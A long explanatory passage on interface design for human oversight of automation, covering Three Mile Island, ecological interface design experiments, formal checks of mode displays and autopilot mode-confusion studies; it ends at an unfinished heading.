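These results are for the grid in normal condition, and the program found each in under ten seconds. When trust is high, the task determines the size of the display, because it takes 17 phases to know what is happening around the substation.

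At the other end of the scale, the method puts everything on the display because brevity is its last priority. But an operator who has stopped trusting the automation is probably also short of time, and three times as many numbers may not help. The designer also has to choose the trust level, since the method doesn't measure how much a particular operator trusts the machine or whether that trust is justified.

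The calculation covers smoothly changing quantities such as position and phase, while displays of discrete modes need a different kind of check.

### Whether people can do the reconstruction

Both papers assume that the operator understands the displayed quantities and their rates of change. This is reasonable for some displays. A driver who sees a speedometer needle rising knows that the car is accelerating. The abnormal-operation display for the drones requires much more, since the operator would have to judge how fast two accelerations are changing, know the rule that governs the followers and solve a set of equations, all while flying the leader.

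The 2020 paper includes the ability in its definition of a user with situation awareness, so its results can't be evidence that people have it. Neither demonstration involved an operator looking at a display. The drone example was a simulation, and the grid example was a calculation on a model.

The method is still useful for finding gaps. If even a perfect observer couldn't reconstruct a variable from the display, no operator could, however well trained. But a display being sufficient by this calculation means only that the information is there. A cautious designer could then have a computer reconstruct the variables and display them, so that the operator of the drones would see all four positions and four speeds instead of having to infer six of those eight values.

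### A command and its effect

In the accident at Three Mile Island, a nuclear power station in Pennsylvania, the operators had many clues to a hidden state but didn't infer it. On 28 March 1979, the pumps feeding water to the steam generators of the second reactor stopped. Pressure in the reactor's cooling system rose, and a relief valve correctly opened to release it. The valve should have closed 13 seconds into the accident, but it stuck open and cooling water began to escape.

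A light on the control panel led the operators to believe that the valve had closed. The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island found that the light showed only that the control system had sent the signal to close. In the notation above, the valve's position was part of the state *x*, but no row of *C* contained it. The signal matched the valve's position as long as the valve worked. A log of an AI agent's commands has the same weakness.

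Other instruments did respond to the leak. The temperature in the pipe below the valve reached 285°F, and one of the plant's procedures listed 200°F as a sign that the valve was open. The crew knew that the pipe usually ran hot because of a small leak, and attributed the rest to heat left over from when the valve had opened. An alarm also indicated that water was collecting at the bottom of the containment building.

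The most misleading reading was the water level in the pressurizer, the tank that regulates pressure in the cooling system. The level rose while the pressure fell, because steam was forming elsewhere in the system and pushing water into the tank. The operators had learned to prevent the system from filling completely, so they cut the emergency water supply from 1,000 gallons a minute to less than 100. The President's Commission concluded that if they had left the supply alone, the reactor core would not have been damaged, even with the valve stuck open.

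The leak lasted for over two hours. A perfect observer with a correct model of the plant could probably have found it within minutes from the instruments in the room, so the accident is evidence against assuming that people will work out everything a display allows them to. The operators also had poor training and inadequate procedures, so the accident doesn't show how much the display was to blame. In 1977 the same kind of valve had stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant, where operators also wrongly interfered with the emergency water. Neither the manufacturer nor the regulator passed on the correct response to other plants.

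The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission afterwards required plants to show the position of relief and safety valves in the control room, as its *Task II.D* records. Its *References and Guidance* lists a rule on "direct indication" of valve position among the regulations for instruments and controls. EPRI, the US electricity industry's research institute, evaluated sensors that attach to the outside of a valve or the pipe next to it and pick up the noise of steam rushing through. This noise is closer than the valve's position to what the operator wants to know, because a valve can reach its closed position and still leak.

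### Too many alarms

More than 100 alarms went off in the first minutes of the accident at Three Mile Island. According to the President's Commission, the operators had no way to suppress the unimportant ones. The printer that recorded the alarms fell more than an hour behind events and at one point jammed. Craig Faust, one of the two operators in the control room when the accident began, later testified that he would have liked to throw the alarm panel away because it gave him no useful information.

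The panel was a poor guide even on ordinary days. A shift supervisor told the President's Commission that there had never been fewer than 52 alarms lit. A lamp that is always on carries no information and makes a newly lit one harder to spot. The panel also had lights that correctly showed that two valves on the emergency feedwater lines were closed when they should have been open, but a maintenance tag covered one light and the crew missed the other. They found the closed valves eight minutes into the accident.

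Burns and Roe, the engineering firm that designed the plant, recognized the danger of too many alarms during the design, but the problem remained unsolved. An operator complained to his superiors about the control room after an incident in April 1978, but the utility changed nothing. The President's Commission said that the room might be adequate for normal operation but was seriously deficient in an accident.

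Alarm floods arise because designers tend to consider alarms one at a time. Each alarm is reasonable when it signals an isolated fault. But when a reactor shuts down, dozens of flows, pressures and temperatures leave their usual ranges together, and every resulting alarm is accurate. A computer could hide the alarms that normally follow a shutdown, but someone has to choose them in advance. In an accident that nobody foresaw, the computer could hide an alarm that the operators need.

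Regulators have mostly approached the problem through the control room as a whole. NRC's *Task I.D* covers the design reviews that followed the accident and refers to requirements for a safety parameter display system, a screen that shows the most important plant variables together. This gives the operator somewhere to look while the alarms are sounding, though it too depends on someone having chosen the right variables. *Task I.D* also describes a proposal for indicators that would show when a safety system has been bypassed or is out of service, which could prevent errors such as those caused by misaligned valves.

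### Drawing the constraints

The Three Mile Island control room had plenty of data, but its layout did little to show how the readings should relate to each other. Danish engineer Jens Rasmussen and Canadian engineer Kim Vicente proposed ecological interface design as a remedy. They aimed to show the physical laws and limits that govern a plant on the display, so that the operator can see when something has broken them. *Ecological Interface Design* (2019), a review of more than thirty years of this work, describes its purpose as supporting decisions and problem solving.

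The designer begins with Rasmussen's abstraction hierarchy, which describes the same plant at five levels. For a tank that supplies warm water, it might look like this:

| Level | The warm-water tank |
|---|---|
| Purpose | Deliver 7 litres a second at 40°C |
| Underlying laws and priorities | Conservation of mass and energy |
| General functions | Supplying, storing and heating water |
| Equipment | The pump, valves and heater, and their settings |
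| Physical form | Where the parts are and what they look like |

Moving down a level explains how the plant does something, and moving up explains why. A traditional display mostly shows equipment, usually as a diagram of pipes and valves with a number beside each. An ecological display also shows the upper levels, especially the laws.

For the tank, conservation of mass means that

rate of change of volume = inflow − outflow

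If 10 litres a second flow into a tank and 7 flow out, the volume should rise by 3 litres a second. If it rises by only 1, then 2 litres a second are unaccounted for. With a traditional display, an operator has to notice three separate numbers and do this calculation. An ecological display can show the inflow and outflow as bars, with the inflow on top, and join their ends with a line whose slope shows how fast the level should be changing. If the slope shows that the level should be rising but the level is steady, the tank is leaking or an instrument is wrong.

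The drawing does not need a separate alarm for each possible leak, because every leak upsets the same balance. The operator also has to infer less than with the drone display, because the expected rate of change is visible as a slope.

The choice of graphics draws on another of Rasmussen's ideas, which divides behaviour into three kinds. Skill-based behaviour is a practised response to what a person sees or feels, as when an operator turns a valve to keep a marker on a line. In rule-based behaviour, a person recognises a familiar sign and follows a known procedure. Knowledge-based behaviour is reasoning about a situation for which the person has no procedure, and it is slow and prone to error. A good ecological display lets operators rely on skills and rules wherever possible, and also helps them reason through situations that neither covers.

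Good graphics can't make up for the wrong measurements. At Three Mile Island, a balance display that used the pressurizer level to measure water in the system would have shown the water rising and reinforced the crew's mistake. The designer has to know which variables reflect the quantity the law governs, and these can be different in an accident than in normal operation.

### What the experiments found

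Much of the early evidence comes from laboratory simulations. *Ecological Interface Design and Fault Management Performance* describes a six-month experiment with DURESS II, a simulation of an industrial process that moves and heats water. The experiment compared people using an ecological display with people using a traditional diagram of pipes and instruments. Both groups started up, tuned and shut down the process, and dealt with routine and unusual faults. The length of the study matters because people may perform worse with an unfamiliar display in the first hour than after months of practice.

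*Providing Operator Support during Monitoring for Unanticipated Events through Ecological Interface Design* (Lau, Jamieson and colleagues, 2008) reports that many laboratory studies had found benefits from ecological interface design, mainly in problem solving. A study of professional operators in a petrochemical simulator had confirmed many of these findings. Two studies of power generation had used students, who may not behave as plant operators do.

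Lau and colleagues therefore tested six licensed crews in a full simulator of a 1,200-megawatt boiling water reactor, identical to the one the crews worked at. The ecological displays covered only the side of the plant with the steam turbine, so the results concern the six turbine operators. They used three types of display:

- traditional displays, which were computer versions of the plant's original wall panels;
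- advanced displays, which added some graphics and small trend charts to the same diagrams;
- ecological displays, with the traditional ones available for the parts of the plant that these didn't cover.

Alarms looked the same in all three. After six hours of training, each crew worked through six scenarios over two days. Plant procedures covered the faults in three of the scenarios, and the other three involved unfamiliar faults that no procedure could resolve. Each scenario began with five to ten minutes of monitoring before the first alarm, then roughly half an hour dealing with the fault. An expert awarded points for actions that specialists had listed in advance as the best response. The researchers then adjusted the scores for how difficult the operators had found the work.

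The researchers expected the ecological displays to be better overall, and especially with unfamiliar faults. Overall, the three types did not differ significantly (p = 0.41). The ecological displays had a marked advantage in one situation, which was monitoring before the first alarm when the fault was unfamiliar. Differences elsewhere were negligible:

| | Before the first alarm | After the first alarm |
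|---|---|---|
| Fault covered by procedures | Negligible difference | Negligible difference |
| Unfamiliar fault | Ecological displays better | Negligible difference |

The evidence for this pattern is moderate. It accounted for 12% of the variation in scores (F(2, 9) = 6.08, p = 0.02), but the analysis tested seven effects, so the probability of getting at least one such result by chance was higher than 2%. Each operator also met each combination of display and fault type only once, so a single scenario that happened to suit the ecological displays could have strongly influenced the result.

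The advantage did appear where it would be most valuable. Before the first alarm, operators have only the display to go on, and finding a fault early gives them time to act. In the unfamiliar scenarios, the designers of the alarms and procedures had not prepared for the fault, but operators can still see on the display that a balance doesn't add up, whatever the cause.

The lack of any benefit after the first alarm is harder to explain, because the theory predicts one. Lau and colleagues suggest that dealing with a fault includes many actions that need little problem solving, such as carrying out a plan the operator has already made. They also point out that operators took control actions the same way with all three types of display. Both explanations are plausible, but they proposed them after seeing the results.

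The experiment also does not show whether the operators gained more from the choice of variables or from the way the displays presented them. The ecological displays differed from the others in both respects, and Lau and colleagues believe that both helped. To separate the two effects, an experiment would have to show operators the same variables both as plain numbers and as ecological graphics.

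## Checking that an interface matches the machine's modes

Modes change in jumps, unlike the positions of the drones or the phases of the power grid. A driver who knows a car's exact speed may still not know what moving the gear lever will do. The designer of a machine with modes has to check whether the display's labels and the manual together are enough for the user to predict how the machine will respond to each input.

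Michael Heymann and Asaf Degani's *Formal Analysis and Automatic Generation of User Interfaces* (2007) describes a method for checking whether an interface matches the machine's modes. They call an interface correct if someone with only the display and the manual can carry out the specified task reliably, and succinct if it contains no more information than that requires. The method can be used to test an existing interface or to derive one that is correct and succinct.

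### Comparing two models

The machine model lists every internal state and, for each event, the state that follows. Events include the user's inputs and the changes the machine makes by itself. The user model is the description of the machine that an analyst can build from its display and manual alone. It has one state for each label on the display, and its rules for moving between states come from the manual. It differs from an operator's mental model, which can be wrong even when the manual is right.

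The check represents the user's task as specification classes, which are groups of machine states. The user must be able to tell which class the machine is in, but the task doesn't require distinguishing between states in the same class. If a driver needs to know only whether the transmission is in Low, Medium or High, those are the three classes.

To compare the models, the analyst starts them in matching states, applies the same events to both and records each resulting pair of machine state and label. Three kinds of pair reveal a fault:

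- **Error state:** the machine is in one specification class and the label belongs to another. For example, the transmission is in Medium when the user model has reached High.
- **Restricting state:** the user can trigger a change that the user model leaves out. If the manual omits a downshift, a driver who knocks the lever will get a mode change that nothing had led them to expect.
- **Augmenting state:** the user model includes a change that the machine cannot make, such as a downshift from the lowest mode.

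The interface is correct if no sequence of events leads to any of these pairs. The user model must also specify a single result for each input, because a driver can't predict the next mode from a rule with two possible results.

### A transmission with eight states

Heymann and Degani's vehicle transmission has eight internal states grouped into three modes. The lever rules below are illustrative, but they lead to the same faults as theirs and to a correct display of the same size.

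| Machine state | Push lever up | Pull lever down |
|---|---|---|
| low-1 | medium-1 | no effect |
| low-2 | medium-1 | no effect |
| low-3 | high-1 | no effect |
| medium-1 | high-1 | low-1 |
| medium-2 | high-1 | low-3 |
| high-1 | no effect | medium-2 |
| high-2 | no effect | medium-2 |
| high-3 | no effect | medium-2 |

The transmission also shifts automatically between states within a mode as speed and load change. The driver doesn't have to predict these shifts, but the display must change whenever a shift changes the label. The driver's task is to know the current mode and to predict the mode after any series of lever movements, as long as no automatic shift occurs along the way.

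The obvious display has three labels, Low, Medium and High. It always shows the right mode, but the driver can't tell from it what pushing the lever up from Low will do. The machine goes to Medium if it is in low-1 or low-2, and to High if it is in low-3, and the display shows "Low" in all three cases.

A designer might fix this by splitting Low into "Low A", which would cover low-1 and low-2, and "Low B", which would cover low-3. With Medium and High, the interface would then have four labels. Pushing up would always give Medium from Low A and High from Low B.

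The trouble has moved to Medium. Pulling the lever down leads to Low A from medium-1 and to Low B from medium-2, but the manual can give only one result for "Medium". Suppose it gives Low B. A driver starting in medium-1 who pulls the lever down and then pushes it up goes through these pairs:

| Lever movement | Machine state | Label in the user model |
|---|---|---|
| Start | medium-1 | Medium |
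| Pull down | low-1 | Low B |
| Push up | medium-1 | High |

The last pair, "medium-1, High", is an error state. The second pair isn't, because low-1 and Low B both belong to the Low class. An analyst who checked only one lever movement would therefore miss the fault. Changing the manual's rule to Low A doesn't help, because the same two movements from medium-2 would then put the machine in High while the user model predicted Medium. A display connected directly to the transmission would correct the label after the first movement, but the driver still could not predict the outcome before moving the lever.

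### Finding the smallest correct display

The designer could keep splitting labels until the faults disappeared, but might end up with more labels than necessary. Heymann and Degani's algorithm instead starts with all the machine's states and finds which of them can safely share a label.

Eight states make 8 × 7 / 2 = 28 pairs. The algorithm first rejects every pair whose states belong to different specification classes. It then rejects a pair if an input works in only one of its two states, or if the same input leads the two states to a pair it has already rejected. It repeats this second check until a full pass rejects nothing new. The pairs that remain are compatible.

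In the table below, "yes" marks a compatible pair of states, "class" means the two states are in different modes, and "up" or "down" is the lever movement that separates them.

| | low-1 | low-2 | low-3 | medium-1 | medium-2 | high-1 | high-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **low-2** | **yes** | | | | | | |
| **low-3** | up | up | | | | | |
| **medium-1** | class | class | class | | | | |
| **medium-2** | class | class | class | down | | | |
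| **high-1** | class | class | class | class | class | | |
| **high-2** | class | class | class | class | class | **yes** | |
| **high-3** | class | class | class | class | class | **yes** | **yes** |

The specification classes eliminate 21 pairs and leave seven. Low-3 can't share a label with low-1 or low-2, because pushing the lever up from low-3 leads to a different mode than it does from the other two. Once the algorithm rejects the pair low-1 and low-3, it must also reject medium-1 and medium-2, because pulling the lever down leads from the medium pair to the low pair. The four-label display failed because it gave medium-1 and medium-2 the same label.

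Four compatible pairs remain: low-1 with low-2, and the three pairs among the High states. Low-1 and low-2 can therefore share a label, as can all three High states. The other three states each need their own, which makes five labels:

| Label | Machine states | Push up | Pull down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low A | low-1, low-2 | Medium A | no effect |
| Low B | low-3 | High | no effect |
| Medium A | medium-1 | High | Low A |
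| Medium B | medium-2 | High | Low B |
| High | high-1, high-2, high-3 | no effect | Medium B |

For each label, every lever movement now has one result. The display can't have fewer than its five labels, because low-1, low-3, medium-1, medium-2 and high-1 are all incompatible with one another, so each needs a different label.

A driver may find five labels for three modes irritating, but the alternative is to change the transmission. If pushing up from low-3 led to Medium, as it does from low-1 and low-2, three labels would be enough. The designer can use the calculation to see how much a quirk in the machine burdens the user.

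### An altitude the crew cannot see

Heymann and Degani's other example is an airliner's autopilot, in which a hidden quantity determines what happens when the crew enters a new altitude. Computer scientist John Rushby studied the same fault using descriptions by Degani and his colleagues. Rushby's *Analyzing Cockpit Interfaces Using Formal Methods* (2001) includes numbers that make the fault easy to follow.

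The crew selects Vertical Speed mode, a climb of 2,000 feet per minute and a target of 27,000 feet. At 25,000 feet the autopilot switches by itself to Capture mode, which levels the aircraft off gently at the target. This is an indirect mode change, meaning a mode change that the machine makes without an immediately preceding command to change mode. At 26,000 feet the crew enters a different altitude:

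| New altitude (feet) | What the aircraft does |
|---|---|
| 27,500 | Climbs and levels off at 27,500 |
| 26,500 | Climbs and levels off at 26,500 |
| 25,500 | Descends and levels off at 25,500 |
| 24,500 | Climbs without limit |

The autopilot compares the new altitude with the altitude at which Capture began, here 25,000 feet. In a climb, if the new altitude is higher, the aircraft flies to it and levels off. If the new altitude is lower, the autopilot returns to Vertical Speed mode with no altitude limit, and the aircraft keeps climbing away from the altitude the crew just requested.

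The display does not show the reference altitude, which is the altitude at which the aircraft entered Capture mode. Two aircraft could therefore pass 26,000 feet in Capture mode with identical displays, even though one entered the mode at 25,000 feet and the other at 25,800. If both crews then set the altitude to 25,500 feet, the first aircraft descends to it and the second climbs without limit. In Heymann and Degani's terms, one input leads from the same label to two specification classes.

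A crew ran into this fault in 1989. Their aircraft was climbing through 26,500 feet toward 27,000 when air traffic control cleared it to descend to 24,000. The first officer entered the new altitude, but the autopilot was already in Capture mode and the aircraft kept climbing at about 300 feet per minute. No altitude warning sounded, and neither pilot noticed until the controller asked for their altitude, which was then 28,500 feet.

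Rushby tested two beliefs a pilot might hold. The first is that in Capture mode the aircraft always flies to the selected altitude, which is true in the most common cases. A pilot who believes this will be surprised by an unlimited climb. The second, implied by the training manual, is that the aircraft will level off only if the new altitude is ahead of its current position. A pilot who believes this expects an unlimited climb after entering 25,500 feet, but the aircraft descends instead. No rule that uses only the information on the display is better. A pilot could watch for the change to Capture mode and note the altimeter reading at that moment, but Rushby considers this feasible only in theory.

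Rushby suggests two remedies. One is a light beside the altitude window that is on whenever the aircraft is going to level off. It would go out when the crew entered 24,500 feet, so they would learn the result just after making the change. The other is to redesign the autopilot so that changing the altitude during Capture always sends the aircraft to the new altitude. The crew could then predict the result before making the change. The crew in the 1989 incident proposed preventing the aircraft from climbing above its last assigned altitude, which would have kept them out of other aircraft's airspace. Rushby objects that this would still not give pilots a simple, accurate rule.

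### Searching for mismatches by computer

Failures of this kind are hard to anticipate because they come from unexpected interactions between parts of a system, as Bolton, Bass and Siminiceanu point out in *Using Formal Verification to Evaluate Human-Automation Interaction*. Test pilots in a simulator can try only a small fraction of the possible sequences. A model checker is a program that explores all of them, if the model has a finite number of states.

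Rushby (2002), in *Using model checking to help discover mode confusions and other automation surprises*, describes the technique with a case from the MD-88 airliner. During a NASA simulator study, a crew was climbing from 2,100 feet to an assigned 5,000. The captain had armed altitude capture, so the autopilot was due to level the aircraft off by itself. Shortly after the aircraft passed 4,000 feet, the autopilot automatically switched to its altitude-capture pitch mode and disarmed capture. A tenth of a second later, the captain adjusted the vertical speed, which put the autopilot back in Vertical Speed mode. Because capture was no longer armed, nothing now limited the climb. The captain noticed at 5,000 feet, and the aircraft levelled off at about 5,500.

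For the search, Rushby described the autopilot with two variables, the pitch mode and whether capture was armed. He then wrote down a mental model that a pilot might plausibly have, in which capture stays active from when the pilot arms it until the aircraft reaches the altitude or the pilot cancels it. The model leaves out the intermediate pitch mode, which is reasonable if that mode is only the autopilot's way of levelling off.

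The two descriptions agree if the pilot's model has capture active exactly when the autopilot either has capture armed or is in the altitude-capture pitch mode. Rushby ran them side by side in Murφ, a state-exploration program from Stanford, which looked for any sequence of events that broke this rule. It took 0.24 seconds to find one:

| Event | Pitch mode | Capture armed? | Capture active in the pilot's model? |
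|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Vertical Speed | No | No |
| Pilot arms capture | Vertical Speed | Yes | Yes |
| Aircraft nears the altitude | Altitude capture | No | Yes |
| Pilot selects vertical speed | Vertical Speed | No | Yes |

The third row is consistent because the autopilot is still going to level off. In the fourth row, the autopilot is no longer going to level off, so the pilot's model is wrong. This sequence caught out the crew in the simulator.

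*An Automated Method To Detect Potential Mode Confusions* (Rushby, Crow and Palmer, 1999) describes a fault similar to the one in the three-label transmission display. It groups the autopilot's two level-off states into one, "capture active", to match the pilot's model. Selecting vertical speed can then either leave capture active or end it, depending on which of the two states the autopilot is in.

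Repairing the design was harder than finding the fault. Nancy Leveson and Everett Palmer, who had analysed the case by hand, proposed keeping capture armed until the autopilot enters Altitude Hold mode. When Rushby made this change, Murφ found a new mismatch, in which a pilot who selected Altitude Hold during the climb would disarm capture without expecting to. He then changed the design so that Altitude Hold only suspends capture, but the program found another mismatch. If the pilot pressed the capture button again to cancel while the aircraft was already levelling off, it would level off anyway. Rushby fixed this by disabling the button during that phase. The program then searched all seven reachable states and found no more mismatches.

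Leveson and Palmer had warned that their repair might have side effects, but their analysis did not report the one involving Altitude Hold. This is fairly good evidence that automatic search is useful, since a careful reader has the best chance of noticing everything in a design this small. It is weaker evidence about the MD-88 itself, because Rushby writes that he does not know whether his model matches the real autopilot, and he chose his last repair for convenience.

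He also used the model to test whether a display would help. He added a pilot who sometimes misremembers whether capture is armed, and a light that shows whether it is. If the pilot checked the light before every action, no action had an unexpected result. Without the light, the program found many errors.

### What counts as a plausible pilot

An analyst can build Heymann and Degani's user model from the display and the manual, without any psychology, whereas Rushby's method requires guessing what pilots believe. The two autopilots show why both approaches are useful.

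In the altitude-entry case, every possible user model fails because the display lacks necessary information. In the MD-88 case, the display showed both variables in Rushby's model. One window showed the pitch mode, and another went blank when the autopilot disarmed capture. A pilot who read both windows and knew the full rules could have predicted the unlimited climb. An interface with a complete manual could therefore pass Heymann and Degani's test and still surprise a pilot who uses a simpler rule. Rushby's search finds this problem because it starts from the simpler rule.

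The weak point is the choice of that rule. If the analyst makes the imagined pilot too naive, the search will find surprises that no trained pilot would experience. If the imagined pilot knows everything in the manual, the search will miss faults like the one on the MD-88. Rushby answers that a plausible belief is enough because he is looking for error-prone designs, not describing a particular person. That is reasonable for finding faults, but a search that finds none clears the design only for pilots whose beliefs match the model.

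Later researchers have tried to use data instead of guessing at the operator's mental model. *Survey of Human Models for Verification of Human-Machine Systems* (2023) describes a proposal to build mental models from questionnaires and then refine them until the analyst reaches the smallest one that is safe. It also covers ADEPT, a tool for designing automation interfaces. Researchers have used ADEPT to check for mode confusion by comparing a system with a mental model. According to the survey, extracting an accurate mental model from an operator is still difficult.

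### Larger systems and real accidents

Murφ needed to search only a few states for the MD-88 and a few hundred for the altitude-entry fault. Model checkers routinely handle tens of millions, but the number of states grows quickly as variables are added. A machine with 20 independent on/off variables has 1,048,576 states, and a table like the one for the transmission would have to cover about 550 billion pairs of them. Analysts therefore have to simplify their models. Rushby, for example, reduced the altitude to eleven levels and left out the speed of the climb.

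Gelman, Feigh and Rushby (2013), in *Example of a Complementary Use of Model Checking and Agent-Based Simulation*, combined an exhaustive search with a simulation that follows events over time. They applied both to an incident on Tarom flight 381, in which an Airbus's automatic speed protection surprised the crew. The combination suits such cases because both the discrete mode logic and the aircraft's continuous motion matter.

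Byrnes and Sturton (2019) applied the approach to cars in *Finding Safety-Critical Causes of Mode Confusion Using Model Checking*. They looked for two kinds of ambiguity in a specification: places where engineers could follow it and still build systems that behave differently from one another, and places where the system doesn't effectively communicate its internal state to the driver. They found 23 nondeterministic transitions, which they traced to three major ambiguities, and 52 transitions that violated at least one interface requirement. The nondeterministic transitions matter for Heymann and Degani's method too, because their calculation can't begin until someone has settled what the machine does.

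In *Analyses of the Boeing 737MAX Accidents*, Barshi, Degani and colleagues used formal models and psychology to examine the two fatal accidents in which crews could not overcome the effects of MCAS, a flight-control program. Analysis after an accident is easier than prediction in one respect, because the investigators already know which part of the machine to model.

### What a correct interface guarantees

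A proof that an interface is correct applies to a model of the machine, so it is only as reliable as that model. Rushby's search could find the altitude-entry fault because his model included the altitude at which Capture began. Without that variable, the search would have found nothing wrong. The method also requires a machine that always responds the same way to the same event in the same state, which most AI agents do not do.

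The proof depends just as much on the specification classes. The five-label transmission display treats the three High states as identical. If those states differ in the power available for overtaking, a driver who cares about that needs more labels. A driver who only needs to know the current mode, not predict the next one, could manage with three. The algorithm doesn't determine which driver to design for.

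Even with the right model and task, a correct interface is only one that gives the operator enough information. Rushby acknowledges that his method doesn't address operators who can't recall the right mental model or have too much to attend to. His analysis assumes that the pilot checks the light before every action, but the MD-88 captain had a tenth of a second to notice a blank window.

Memory is a particular problem because the comparison can assume that the user has kept track of every event since the start. Andre and Degani (1997), in *Do You Know What Mode You're In?*, describe a case in which a driver forgot that his cruise control was on. Degani had set it to 40 miles per hour in slow traffic. When the traffic sped up, he pressed the accelerator and drove at 60 for about ten miles, by which time he had forgotten about the cruise control. He took his foot off the pedal to slow down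 on an exit ramp. Just below 40, the cruise control took over again, and he lost control of the car as it sped into an empty intersection.

A driver with a perfect memory could have predicted this, because the cruise control followed simple rules. But its switches looked the same whether it was only on or also had a speed stored, and the car had no indicator for either state. Andre and Degani therefore set a stricter requirement that the user be able to tell the machine's state from the display without having to remember any past action. The cruise control fails this requirement even when the driver fully understands how it works.

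## Mode confusion on the flight deck: what the studies found

Heymann and Degani's method can show that a display contains enough information, but researchers have to study pilots to learn whether they use it. Since the 1980s, researchers have surveyed airline pilots, watched them train and tracked their eye movements in simulators. The best-documented studies concern Boeing airliners.

### Where pilots set targets and read modes

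Pilots instruct the automation in two places. *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application* (Sarter and Woods, 1993) describes both for the Boeing 737-300. The first is the mode control panel, a set of knobs and buttons for short-term instructions. The pilot dials in a speed, heading, altitude or vertical speed, then presses the button for a mode that will follow it.

The second is the flight management computer, which handles longer plans. Pilots use a keyboard and small screen, called the control display unit, to type in a route with its altitudes and speeds. The computer then flies the aircraft from one target to the next in two modes, LNAV (lateral navigation) and VNAV (vertical navigation).

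A plan typed into the computer has no effect until the pilot activates LNAV and VNAV with the buttons on the mode control panel. The altitude selected on the panel can also override the plan. If the pilot hasn't selected a lower altitude there, the aircraft stays level when it reaches the planned descent point.

The flight mode annunciator is a group of abbreviations on each pilot's main flight display. It shows the active thrust, pitch and roll modes and any armed modes, which will take over when some condition is met. In *Autoflight Audit*, a magazine article on flight safety, Rosenkrans (2008) cites a Boeing estimate that a typical airliner has about 25 thrust, lateral and vertical modes. On the 737-300, a pilot can change altitude in at least five ways.

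### One mode change from trigger to discovery

Rosenkrans quotes a 737-700 captain's report from December 2007 that shows how both pilots can miss an indirect mode change. The aircraft was turning to 325 degrees in Heading Select mode, which stops the turn at the selected heading. At about 300 degrees, it hit turbulence from an aircraft ahead. The roll mode changed to Control Wheel Steering, in which the autopilot follows the pilot's control wheel instead of the selected heading.

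Neither pilot noticed the new mode. The aircraft kept turning for the next 25 degrees, as they expected, so only the annunciator could have alerted them. It then went past 325 degrees, which they also missed. They learned of the problem when an air traffic controller gave them a corrective heading. The captain estimated that they had strayed about 70 degrees off course.

### What pilots found surprising

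In an earlier survey by Earl Wiener, about 55% of Boeing 757 pilots with more than a year on the aircraft agreed that the automation still surprised them. About 20% agreed that it had modes and features they didn't understand. To find out why pilots answered this way, Sarter and Woods asked 887 pilots of the 737-300 at one airline to describe actual incidents. They received 135 replies.

VNAV caused the most trouble. In 38 reports, pilots described problems with how it calculates and follows a path, and in 25 of these they couldn't picture the path or understand what the aircraft did to follow it. Another 28 reports concerned mode changes that the pilots hadn't commanded. The most common was a switch from Vertical Speed mode to Level Change mode, which the autopilot makes if the selected rate of climb or descent takes the airspeed out of its target range. The rate can then change dramatically.

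Fifty-four of the reports were about data entry rather than mode confusion, largely because the airline was using three versions of the software that needed different formats. The survey can't show how common any problem was, since only 15% of the pilots replied and those who had problems to report may have been more likely to do so.

Sarter and Woods then watched ten crews learn to fly the 737-300. The crews mastered the basics within a few sessions, but in the last sessions they still had trouble with uncommanded mode changes and with VNAV. Experienced pilots had described the same problems in the survey.

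### Twenty pilots in a 737 trainer

For their main experiment, Sarter and Woods recruited 14 pilots averaging about 1,000 hours in highly automated aircraft and six who were finishing their training on the 737-300. Each flew a simulated one-hour trip from Los Angeles to San Francisco, with an instructor acting as the other pilot and air traffic control. The researchers built the flight around the difficulties they had already found and asked the pilots questions during quiet periods.

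Fewer than six pilots had difficulty with any of the routine tasks, such as changing the route or flying a holding pattern. They did much worse on less common situations:

| Question | Result |
|---|---|
| How would you abort a takeoff at 40 knots? | 4 of 20 immediately included disconnecting the autothrottle |
| Which mode labels will appear during the takeoff roll? | 5 named both of the important ones |
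| When does go-around mode become available? | 5 knew the altitude |
| How can you leave approach mode after it has captured the approach path? | 3 knew all three ways, 7 knew none |
| What happens if you select too high a rate of climb in Vertical Speed mode? | 9 knew |

The first answer matters because the autothrottle is still driving the engines to takeoff power at 40 knots. If the pilot pulls the throttles back without disconnecting it, the throttles will move forward again. Above 64 knots, the pilot can move them freely. Six pilots wrongly thought that pressing the approach mode button a second time would turn the mode off.

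The pilots answered these questions aloud, so some might have done better with their hands on the controls. Two said they would hold the throttles back "just in case", though a pilot who doesn't expect the throttles to move may not think to do this. Since the researchers chose situations likely to cause trouble, the failure rates don't apply to an average flight.

During the final descent in the simulation, the researchers cut the radio signal that guides the aircraft down to the runway. The symbols that depend on the signal vanished from the main flight display. Some pilots took several minutes to notice, even though they were looking straight at the display. The researchers didn't time the delays precisely, but removing symbols seems a poor way to alert pilots to a fault.

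Pilots also entered new targets but forgot to activate a mode that would follow them. Five of the six trainees did this, nine times in all, but only two of the 14 experienced pilots did, once each. Experience helped, but it didn't always make pilots aware of gaps in their knowledge. One participant said afterwards, "I never knew that I did not know this."

### Three conditions for a surprise

Woods and Sarter (1998), in *Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents*, conclude from this and later work that the risk of an automation surprise is greatest when three conditions occur together:

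- The automation acts without an immediately preceding instruction from the crew.
- The crew's mental model of how it works has gaps.
- The automation gives weak feedback about what it is doing and what it will do next.

The conditions reinforce each other. A pilot who doesn't know that a steep climb can trigger Level Change mode has no reason to look for the new label when the speed drops. Weak feedback, in turn, makes it harder for the pilot to learn this from the event. Woods and Sarter inferred the conditions from patterns across many cases, not from an experiment that varied each one separately, so it isn't clear how much each contributes.

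The studies also found that crews usually discover a misunderstanding from what the aircraft does rather than from the displays. The annunciator shows the name of a mode, but the pilot must work out what the aircraft will do in that mode, which takes the same knowledge that the pilot lacks. The pilot does not need that knowledge to notice that the aircraft has flown through its assigned altitude.

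Pilots who rely on the aircraft's motion to reveal the mistake may notice it too late. One crew in the 1993 survey had planned to cruise at 31,000 feet, but air traffic control told them to level off at 29,000. They didn't correct the cruise altitude in the computer, so the aircraft didn't begin its planned descent. By the time they worked out why, the airspeed had fallen from 280 knots to 190. They started the descent themselves, and the computer then put the aircraft into a dive of 6,000 feet a minute to get back to its path, which set off an alert at air traffic control.

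Rosenkrans describes a 1995 simulator experiment that gives more direct evidence that a label is not enough. The researchers changed the vertical mode without any command from the pilots. Eleven of the twelve pilots strayed significantly from the intended flight path, even though the annunciator showed every change normally.

### Where pilots look

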